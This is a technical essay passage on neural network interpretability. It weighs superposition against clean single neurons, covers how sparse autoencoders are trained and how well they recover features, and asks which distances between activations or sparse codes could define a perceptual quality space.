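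Under this mechanism, overlap between two features' directions means that the features tend to occur together. December and Christmas occur together without being alike, as do a tomato's redness and roundness. Two shades of red are very alike but can never fill the same spot at once. A network that arranged colour features by co-occurrence alone could therefore place red closer to round and scarlet further from crimson. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) warns that forcing directions to be at right angles may distort the underlying concepts. That warning is fair wherever overlap tracks likeness, which co-occurrence does not guarantee.

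Helpful overlap also depends on how many neurons a network has. In a test with 12 features correlated in a circle, the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues reproduced the circle when they had fewer than six neurons. With six to ten neurons, they mostly placed features in opposite pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared. In the networks trained on text, the months became almost orthogonal at a width where the first ten Roman numerals still lay in order. Rosenthal allows perceivers to differ, so a defender of raw activations can accept that networks of different widths have different quality spaces. The defender will find it harder to accept that January stops being more like February than like August just because the network has enough neurons to represent each month more accurately.

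Some geometry doesn't depend on overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using pairs in which the cities were uncorrelated. It learned two features whose strengths were the coordinates of each city. Keeping only these coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. If a network represented a range of shades by strengths like these, along directions at right angles, nearby shades would have nearby activations without any contribution from *G*, and the feature distances would be graded too.

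When two features overlap, the way the network reads them can show whether the overlap reflects similarity or only packing. In the pentagon, a feature leaks 0.31 of its strength into each neighbour. An offset of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes that leak completely and leaves 0.69 of the neighbour's own signal when the neighbour is present. The overlap then has no effect on what the toy network does next, so a raw distance that includes it fails the test that the network itself should use the structure. The leak from "December" into "Christmas" passes that test because it raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas" when both words are present.

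Prieto and colleagues sorted the words in a network of 800 neurons and found that neither kind of overlap was rare. A linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a ReLU to filter out interference. Sorting whole features this way is still too coarse, because the same overlap can help reconstruct a word in one passage and interfere in another. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81 per cent of the test passages containing it, the other words improved the result. When words like these appeared without "Beatles", the offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

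## Whether single neurons already serve as distinct dimensions

Several works from late 2026 argue that polysemantic neurons, which first suggested superposition, are rare. If so, an analyst may not need a dictionary to find a network's dimensions, because the layer's neurons would already serve as them.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites it as a reason to think that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two other discouraging results from 2023. When Anthropic's rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A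 project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers later inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were clearly harder to interpret than the features.

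Early evidence suggested that the share of neurons a person could quickly explain depended on a network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an experiment in which a new activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, raised that share from 35 to 60 per cent, though it may have made other features harder to find.

### Clean neurons in image and language models

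Cammarata helped produce the evidence he rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

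Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the retrained one, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 per cent as easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In a small version one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a large version many neurons each cover a specific kind. If superposition explained uninterpretable neurons, a network short of neurons should have used the same neuron for unrelated things. On Cammarata's account, a small network has coarser dimensions and may confuse two cars, but its size would not make it place a car near a cat.

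For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent still lack an explanation. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron that detects one thing starts responding to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

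The percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, so the result changes with how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score. Whether people can interpret a neuron is also a separate question from whether the network uses it as a dimension. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that a network can have concepts that humans cannot interpret, so a neuron that people cannot interpret might still be a distinct dimension.

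Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire have since run more systematic tests, which require a few terms to describe. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a "neuron" in this research is one of the MLP's hidden units. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts.

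Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing that neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

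*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about a password cracker and on another about the author of a Gospel, so its inputs make it look polysemantic. But in both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron is a reasonable dimension for this one respect in which the prompts are alike.

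Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This figure covers single occasions, so it doesn't measure how many neurons have different roles on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

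Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support the same approach with a different measure in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour.

### Replies and contrary evidence

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The falling share fits HOT-4's requirement of sparse coding. The rising number doesn't count against it, because it covers everything the model does with a token, but it does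 mean that a full description of one state needs very many dimensions, even if each is clean.

The same reply describes a problem with routing. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but in two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The inneratom-ai team has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, nor has it run its planned test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

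Routing creates a separate difficulty for a quality space. If two neighbouring shades go to entirely different experts, they have no active expert neurons in common. Their codes are then at right angles however similar the shades are, so the angle between the codes no longer reflects degrees of similarity.

In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire findings rest on and proposes tests with gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. A neuron that responds to one thing in ordinary text might respond to something unrelated in unusual text. It would then serve as a distinct dimension in only part of the quality space.

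*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons are a worse basis for explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier, than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata agrees that older designs have messy deep layers, so this result does not contradict his findings for newer ones, but it shows that an analyst cannot assume clean neurons in every network.

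### What rotation leaves unchanged

Clean neurons would not change the distance between any two states. If *Q* is a rotation, then *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, and for any two activation vectors **a** and **b**

$$(Q\mathbf{a})^{\mathsf T}(Q\mathbf{b})=\mathbf{a}^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q\,\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{a}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{b}.$$

Lengths, cosines and Euclidean distances all depend only on such inner products, so rotation preserves them too.

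Suppose one neuron records a patch's hue and another its width, and two patches of the same hue have activations (1, 1) and (1, 3). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 1.41). The patches are a distance of 2 apart in both cases. But the hue neuron has the same activation for both patches, while their values on the first new axis differ by 1.41 because that axis mixes hue with width.

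The neuron findings therefore matter mainly for the test of whether unrelated dimensions stay separate. With clean neurons, an analyst can compare two patches in hue alone by using only the hue neurons. Clean neurons also remove one reason to distrust raw distances. A layer's neuron axes are at right angles, so if each feature has its own neuron, the layer has none of the overlap that distorts similarity under superposition.

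Even if each neuron is treated as an orthogonal dimension, two colors can be similar by degrees only if they activate some of the same neurons. Suppose scarlet activates one neuron at strength 1 and a second at 0.2, and crimson does the reverse. The cosine between them is 0.38. If an analyst drops the weak activations, the cosine falls to 0, and scarlet is as dissimilar to crimson as it is to blue. Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations barely affected a model's predictions, but doing so could still remove much of the graded similarity.

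### Splitting positive from negative

Counting each pole as a separate feature, as Cammarata does, changes the geometry. Suppose two states differ only on one neuron, which is at +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with every other neuron at zero. Their cosine is −1 and their distance is 2. If the positive and negative activations become two features, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0 and a distance of √2. In general,

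$$d_{\text{split}}^2=d_{\text{raw}}^2-2\sum_{i\,:\,a_i b_i<0}|a_i|\,|b_i| .$$

The sum covers only the neurons on which the two states have opposite signs. Splitting never increases a distance, but it can change which of two states is nearer to a third. For example, a state with only a second neuron active, at 1.2, lies 1.56 from the +1 state under either method. This state is nearer to the +1 state than the −1 state is by raw distance, but farther from it after splitting.

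The right geometry depends on what the poles represent. If one pole means lighter and the other darker, the raw distance correctly treats them as opposites. If they represent two unrelated things, splitting them seems better because it avoids treating them as opposites. This choice arises only when activations can be negative, as they can in the language models above but not in a network whose neurons end in a ReLU.

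The neuron's output complicates the argument for splitting. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, **w**, to the residual stream. The "John" neuron works through its negative activations, so it adds a negative multiple of **w**. States of +1 and −1 therefore send opposite vectors to later layers, even if people describe the poles as unrelated. An analyst who accounts for output direction recovers the raw geometry, because the two poles' outputs have a cosine of −1.

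The strength of a neuron's activation may matter as well as its sign. John Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths. If a neuron worked like that, distances along its axis would not measure more or less of one quality. Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, so the result shows that a direction in a network can work like this, but not that ordinary neurons do.

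### Axes that recur across networks and brains

If a network's axes were arbitrary, retraining it from a different random start should produce similar distances on differently rotated axes. Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this on ResNet20, an image classifier. They matched neurons between copies trained from different random weights, then gradually rotated the axes. Agreement between the copies was highest on the original axes and declined steadily with rotation. Networks with different designs and training data also agreed more than chance would predict, though this falls far short of showing that every neuron has a counterpart.

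A 2024 paper by Khosla, Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher extended the comparison to brains. As *Contravariance Theory* (2026) summarises it, the tuning of single units in networks can align systematically with the tuning of voxels, the small volumes that a brain scan measures. In a 2025 follow-up, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues point out that RSA and similar methods ignore such tuning. These methods analyse only the geometry, so they would give the same score whether or not the axes matched.

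One likely reason for the agreement is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives a layer preferred axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when experimenters used activation functions with different preferred axes, the activations clustered around those axes instead. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, their single-unit axes must match too. Large language models may not be minimal enough for this theorem to apply.

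*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that matching people's brains by anatomy reveals only about ten shared dimensions, and that many more appear once each person's data is rotated separately. This suggests a limit to how far human brains share axes, but it doesn't prove that the axes differ, because two people could have similarly tuned cells in different places, and anatomical matching would miss them.

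A quality space should not depend on arbitrary choices of method. Neurons have an advantage here because they are already part of the network, whereas training a second dictionary on the same activations can yield different features. The analyst still has to choose a layer, a cut-off for weak activations and how to treat positive and negative activations.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all the evidence for clean neurons in language models concerns MLP neurons. MLPs apply an activation function to each neuron separately, but the residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* treats it, to a first approximation, as having no special axes. The distance between two states in the stream is still well defined, but the findings about MLP neurons are no reason to use the stream's coordinates as dimensions.

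In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A method that breaks a model's weights into components also found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, an analyst might use MLP neurons as they are but still need a dictionary for the stream.

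Even if each neuron responds to only one feature, the neurons' output vectors can still overlap in the residual stream. They cannot all be at right angles, because the neurons of all the layers together far outnumber the stream's dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) likewise argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the stream's limited dimensions, which can create connections between unrelated features.

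Shone and Dunlap's other main result is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This may help to combine layers, because an analyst could compare what neurons in different layers contribute. The stream's own coordinates may not be arbitrary either. *Bag of Dims* reports that many features appear there as patterns of positive and negative coordinates, in image and audio networks as well as language models. Up to 20 per cent of the features matched the output of a single neuron on more than 70 per cent of the signs, while none did in random controls.

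## Training a sparse dictionary and checking what it recovers

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, an analyst can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for the features and compare inputs feature by feature. Training an SAE needs no labels, but the method assumes that activations are sums of a few feature directions.

### From activations to a sparse code

The analyst runs the trained network on a large set of inputs and records one layer's activation vector, **y**, for each. Dictionary training then repeats four steps on batches of these vectors.

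1. *Encode.* Multiply **y** by a matrix *E* and add a list of offsets **b**. This gives one number for each latent.
2. *Keep the largest.* Leave the *k* highest numbers as they are and set the rest to zero. The result is the sparse code **h**.
3. *Decode.* Multiply each active latent's decoder direction by the latent's value, then add up the results and a second list of offsets, **c**.
4. *Correct.* Measure how far the rebuilt vector **ŷ** is from **y**, and adjust both lists of offsets, *E* and the decoder directions slightly to reduce the error.

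If the decoder directions are the columns of a matrix *D*, the SAE and its loss are

$$\mathbf{h}=\text{TopK}(E\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=D\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{c},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2 .$$

This is a TopK SAE. An older design replaces TopK with a ReLU and discourages activity with a penalty. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its loss as

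$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lVert\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|h_j|\Bigr].$$

A larger λ makes the codes sparser and the reconstruction worse. The analyst also has to limit the length of the decoder directions, or training could shrink the penalty by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of its direction. The penalty also pulls the values of active latents towards zero, so they tend to be too low for how strongly a feature is present. TopK avoids this but uses the same number of latents for a plain grey square as for a crowded street.

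Some latents may stop activating altogether during training. TopK SAEs often add a second loss term that trains these dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. None of these losses compares the latents with the features themselves, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that they match.

The two-neuron layer from the discussion of superposition shows how the procedure can succeed. Its three feature directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Suppose an SAE has learned them exactly, and its encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each one. For stimulus Q, with activations (0.8, 0.6), the encoder produces 0.8, 0.6 and 1. If *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the largest value, and the resulting code (0, 0, 1) reconstructs Q perfectly. For stimulus P, the encoder produces 1, 0 and 0.8, so the code is (1, 0, 0). P and Q were only 0.63 apart in raw activations, but their codes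 are √2 apart, which is also the distance between their features.

Stimulus R has activations (1, 1) and contains features 1 and 2, so *k* must be 2. Its measurements are 1, 1 and 1.4, and the largest is for the one feature that R lacks.

### When sparse features can be recovered

A better encoder could not fix the error for R, because features 2 and 3 can produce the same activations, and that explanation is just as sparse as the true one. Compressed sensing gives a condition that rules out such ties. Two codes with at most *k* active features each can differ in at most 2*k* entries. If they produce the same activations, the matrix *A* of feature directions maps their difference to zero. Unique recovery therefore requires that *A* map no non-zero vector with 2*k* or fewer non-zero entries to zero. In a plane, one of any three directions is always a combination of the other two, so the example's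 layer can allow unique recovery of every code with one active feature, but not of every code with two.

A usable guarantee needs some margin. The standard one is the restricted isometry property, which requires that, for every vector **v** with at most 2*k* non-zero entries,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\le\lVert A\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 .$$

Random matrices have this property with high probability once the number of neurons *m* reaches some constant times *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number active at once. Theory doesn't fix the constant exactly, but in simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery began to succeed at a constant of about 2. With a million features and 100 active at once, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 920, so a constant of 2 gives about 1,840 neurons,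 well below the 4,096 in a typical transformer layer. Reading the same features with a single linear map would take roughly 20,000 neurons.

The restricted isometry property also limits how much raw distances can differ from feature distances. If **v** is the difference between two inputs' features, ‖*A***v**‖ is the distance between their activations. A common guarantee requires δ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Raw distances then lie between 0.77 and 1.19 times the feature distances, so if one pair of inputs is more than 1.55 times as far apart in features as another, it must also be farther apart in raw activations. This did not hold for P, Q and R, where the pair farthest apart in features, at 1.73, was nearer in activations than the pair at 1.00.

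If a layer meets the textbook condition for recovering its features, the distances between its raw activations therefore roughly preserve large differences, even without an SAE. Recovering the features would still help with finer comparisons and with separating hue from size. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary for recovery, so some layers that don't meet it may have recoverable features and much more distorted distances.

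These guarantees assume that the analyst already knows *A*. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that learning the dictionary from activations is a separate problem from finding the code with a known dictionary. An SAE has to solve both. Classical sparse coding runs a new search for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder this simple always leaves such a gap, even where compressed sensing guarantees a solution. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the intuitive explanation that one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity is not complex enough to undo the compression.

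### Tests with known features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery as a code that equals the true list of features, apart from the order of the latents and any extra latents that stay at zero. An analyst can check this directly only when the true list is available, which usually requires artificial data.

For *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla generated inputs with 64 features, each active 10 per cent of the time, and gave some features more weight in the training loss than others. They then trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress and rebuild the features. The two networks in a pair began with different random weights but were otherwise set up identically. After training, they arranged their shared features differently, and hardly any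 neuron in one had a counterpart in the other with a similar mix of features.

For each network, Longon and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents. The latents correlated better with the true features than the neurons did at all three network sizes, and the advantage grew with the number of neurons. Of their results, this one bears most directly on a quality space because it compares a network's code with that network's own features.

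They also compared the two networks in each pair with the soft-matching score, which pairs up the dimensions of two systems and averages the correlations between paired dimensions. Replacing neurons with latents lowered the score with 8 neurons but raised it sharply with 16 and 32, and with 32 it came close to the maximum of 1.

Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had too few features in common. Compressed sensing suggests that 8 neurons may also be too few to recover the features. On average 6.4 of the 64 features are active, so the number of neurons needed, roughly *k* ln(*n*/*k*), is about 15. Sixteen neurons are just above this and 32 are about double, but 8 are only about half. The estimate is rough, because a network that drops some features has fewer to recover. The two explanations are compatible, since a network with too few neurons has to drop features,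 and two networks may drop different ones.

After showing that superposition can lower similarity scores between networks with identical features, Liu, Issa and colleagues tested whether SAEs could restore the lost agreement. Their artificial inputs had 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at once. They first trained the compression and the TopK encoder together to reproduce the true features, using different random seeds, and measured how well linear regression could predict one network's activations from another's. As the layers got narrower, predictions from raw activations got worse, but predictions from the recovered features stayed almost perfect until the width fell below the compressed-sensing threshold, about 111 neurons for 32 active features.

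This supervised test shows that an SAE-type encoder can work when training includes the right answers and the compression adapts to the encoder. In a second test, Liu, Issa and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the activations alone. Agreement between networks was again much higher than for raw activations, and above the threshold it approached the supervised result. But these SAEs had exactly as many latents as features, and *k* matched the true number of active features, while for a real network both numbers are unknown.

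Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested an SAE's encoder and its learned dictionary separately to find out which one fails. They trained SAEs on some combinations of features and tested them on others, much as one might test an SAE on red stripes after training it on red patches and blue stripes. A search for the best code using the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size up to 10,000 features, while the SAEs did much worse. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the same search but keeping its learned dictionary hardly helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong.

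A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and improving the dictionary did well with up to about 500 features, but it also failed at larger sizes. Learning the directions is therefore a bigger problem in practice than the proved gap in the encoder. For a quality space, wrong directions are also harder to repair, because if the dictionary has mixed hue with size, adjusting the codes cannot separate them.

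### Tests on trained networks

Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and ordinary networks, because a model trained on lists of chess moves has to represent the positions of the pieces, which can be calculated from the moves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes tests of such a model by Karvonen and colleagues, who scored how well single latents tracked each property of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights, so they had recovered something the chess model had learned. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the right answers, scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the dictionaries had missed much of the board information in them.

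For most networks there is no list of true features to check against. Longon and colleagues reasoned that if superposition hides features that two networks share, SAEs should make the networks look more alike. They trained two copies each of two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, from different random seeds. They then trained TopK SAEs on one intermediate and one deep layer and compared the copies on 50,000 photographs.

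In ViT-B/16, latents matched better than neurons in both layers, with a larger gain in the deep one. In ResNet50, latents matched better in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features in ResNet50's intermediate layer may be simple enough that the neurons already separate them, so the SAE adds errors and removes little superposition. If so, whether an SAE shows a layer's features more accurately than the neurons do can depend on the layer, even within one network.

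Linear regression gave further support, as long as only one side used an SAE. Latents from one copy generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than raw activations did. Longon and colleagues also predicted activity in the higher visual areas of the human cortex, using brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. Replacing neurons with latents from SAEs that had never received brain data improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for ViT-B/16 in one person, with similar patterns in three others.

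When both sides used SAEs, however, regression did worse than it did between raw neurons, except in the pair of toy networks with 32 neurons. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, each latent in one code would have had a partner in the other, and regression would have been nearly perfect. Longon and colleagues attribute the worse regression to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant dimensions in the larger codes. They think soft-matching suffers from the same errors, but that raw neurons match so poorly one to one that even a flawed SAE is an improvement. This result matters for a quality space built from codes because such a space needs the codes themselves to be reliable, while good predictions of another network's neurons require only that the useful information be somewhere in the code.

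Liu, Issa and colleagues extended the comparison to DINO, a vision model trained on images without captions, and CLIP, trained on images with captions. They compared 630 pairs of layers. In most cases one layer's sparse code predicted the other layer's activations better than its raw activations did. But they trained the two SAEs in each pair together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}}\lVert\mathbf{y}_i-D_i\,\text{TopK}_k(E_j\mathbf{y}_j)\rVert^2 .$$

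Two of the four terms rewarded each code for rebuilding the other layer's activations. Training therefore partly optimized for better prediction, even though the test used new images. The codes also had twice as many dimensions as the activations, which gives the regression more input variables. The result is compatible with superposition, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from separately trained SAEs would be.

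Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared codes on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy with codes from a TopK SAE, 95.6 per cent with raw activations and 95.8 per cent with codes from the classical method. The SAE codes lost a little information useful for classification, and even the classical method's codes added almost nothing that a linear classifier couldn't find in the raw activations.

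### Agreement between networks and distances within one

Longon and colleagues warn that an SAE might raise agreement by constructing new representations instead of separating the network's own features. They also ran SAEs with random weights to check whether larger and sparser codes alone could produce the gains. That control cannot rule out new structure that an SAE learns in training. Two SAEs trained on the same photographs could both learn regularities in them that neither network uses as features, and this would raise the agreement between their codes.

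Two SAEs can also genuinely agree when both have lost degrees of similarity. Suppose each had one latent per category of object, active at strength 1 for objects in that category and inactive otherwise. If both SAEs classified objects accurately, their codes would agree almost perfectly. But both codes would make any two different categories equally dissimilar, as the code with one neuron per shade does with shades.

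The scores can also stay the same when distances between codes change. Suppose three inputs have the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is nearer to the second than to the third. If an SAE triples the values of the first latent, the distances from the first input become 3 and 2, and the order reverses. Neither score would change, because soft-matching uses correlations, which don't depend on a latent's scale, and regression can divide the latent's weight by three. Similarly, better prediction of the visual cortex shows that information about the brain's responses is easier to extract from the code, but not that distances in the code match distances in the brain or the network.

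Agreement between networks is therefore indirect evidence about one network's quality space. When networks agree, the SAEs are more likely to have found real features, which is a reason to examine distances between their codes, but the agreement doesn't test any of those distances.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

Analysts usually judge an SAE by explained variance, which is reconstruction error on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations:

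$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2}.$$

A high score for explained variance doesn't show that an SAE's decoder directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some decoder direction was above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. If an SAE misses a rare feature, two inputs that differ only in that feature could get the same code, or codes that differ in unrelated latents.

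This was a hard test, since *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 101 and the layer had only 100 dimensions. But the directions could be learned. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. One of the other designs recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

Reconstruction can even improve as recovery gets worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features, including correlated features and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. The features shared 768 dimensions, several times the compressed-sensing unit for 34 active features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of features. The design that reconstructed the activations best selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.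 It recovered features poorly, and as superposition increased, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, because it reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between feature directions.

The Matryoshka SAE recovered features better than the other designs but reconstructed the activations poorly. Its training requires small subsets of its latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Its latents detected their matching features with an average F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the most frequent features.

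Recovery requires more than matching directions, because distances between codes also depend on when each latent is active and how strongly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in artificial data, the number of active latents that gives the most accurate directions differs from the number that gives the most accurate activity. Tuning an SAE for one may therefore make distances based on the other less accurate.

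Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations how much the usual scores depend on learning the directions. They gave SAEs for Gemma-2-2B random decoder directions and, during training, kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. These SAEs explained 0.79 of the variance, only slightly less than the 0.85 for ordinary SAEs. The interpretability score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and the concept detection score from 0.72 to 0.69, while the fact editing score rose from 0.72 to 0.73.

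These directions were not entirely random, since a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, and completely frozen directions explained only 58 per cent of the variance. Another test, in which changing a few latents controlled a known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, did clearly distinguish trained dictionaries from frozen ones. Even so, dictionaries with very different directions can get similar scores on the standard tests, and similar scores do not ensure that they would place the same inputs close together.

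An SAE with low reconstruction error can also distort small differences, because the error is averaged over all the variation in a layer. In the earlier circle of 60 hues, spaced one JND apart, each hue lies about 9.5 steps from the centre. If only hue varies, an SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance has a typical error of 39 per cent of that distance, or 3.7 steps. Even at 99 per cent, the typical error is about one step, the distance between neighbouring hues. Neighbours with the same error stay the right distance apart, but explained variance doesn't show whether their errors match. If a quality space consists of JNDs, as Rosenthal proposes, an SAE can therefore have excellent reconstruction and still get the distances that define the space wrong.

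## Choosing a distance between sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder gives each input a list of coordinates, but its training never compares two inputs, so the analyst has to decide how far apart two lists are. Most of the options are versions of one formula. If **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the codes of two inputs, their similarity is

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\mathsf T}M\,\mathbf{h}_j=\sum_{p,q}M_{pq}\,h_{ip}\,h_{jq}.$$

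*M* is a matrix with a row and a column for every latent. The entry *M*ₚᵩ sets how much similarity two inputs gain when latent *p* is active in one and latent *q* in the other. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is (**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)ᵀ*M*(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ), so choosing a distance mostly means deciding how similar the latents are to each other.

### Latents as separate axes

The simplest table is the identity matrix, which makes every latent similar only to itself. It gives the ordinary cosine and Euclidean distance:

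$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{h}_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_j\rVert},\qquad d_{\text{code}}(i,j)=\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert .$$

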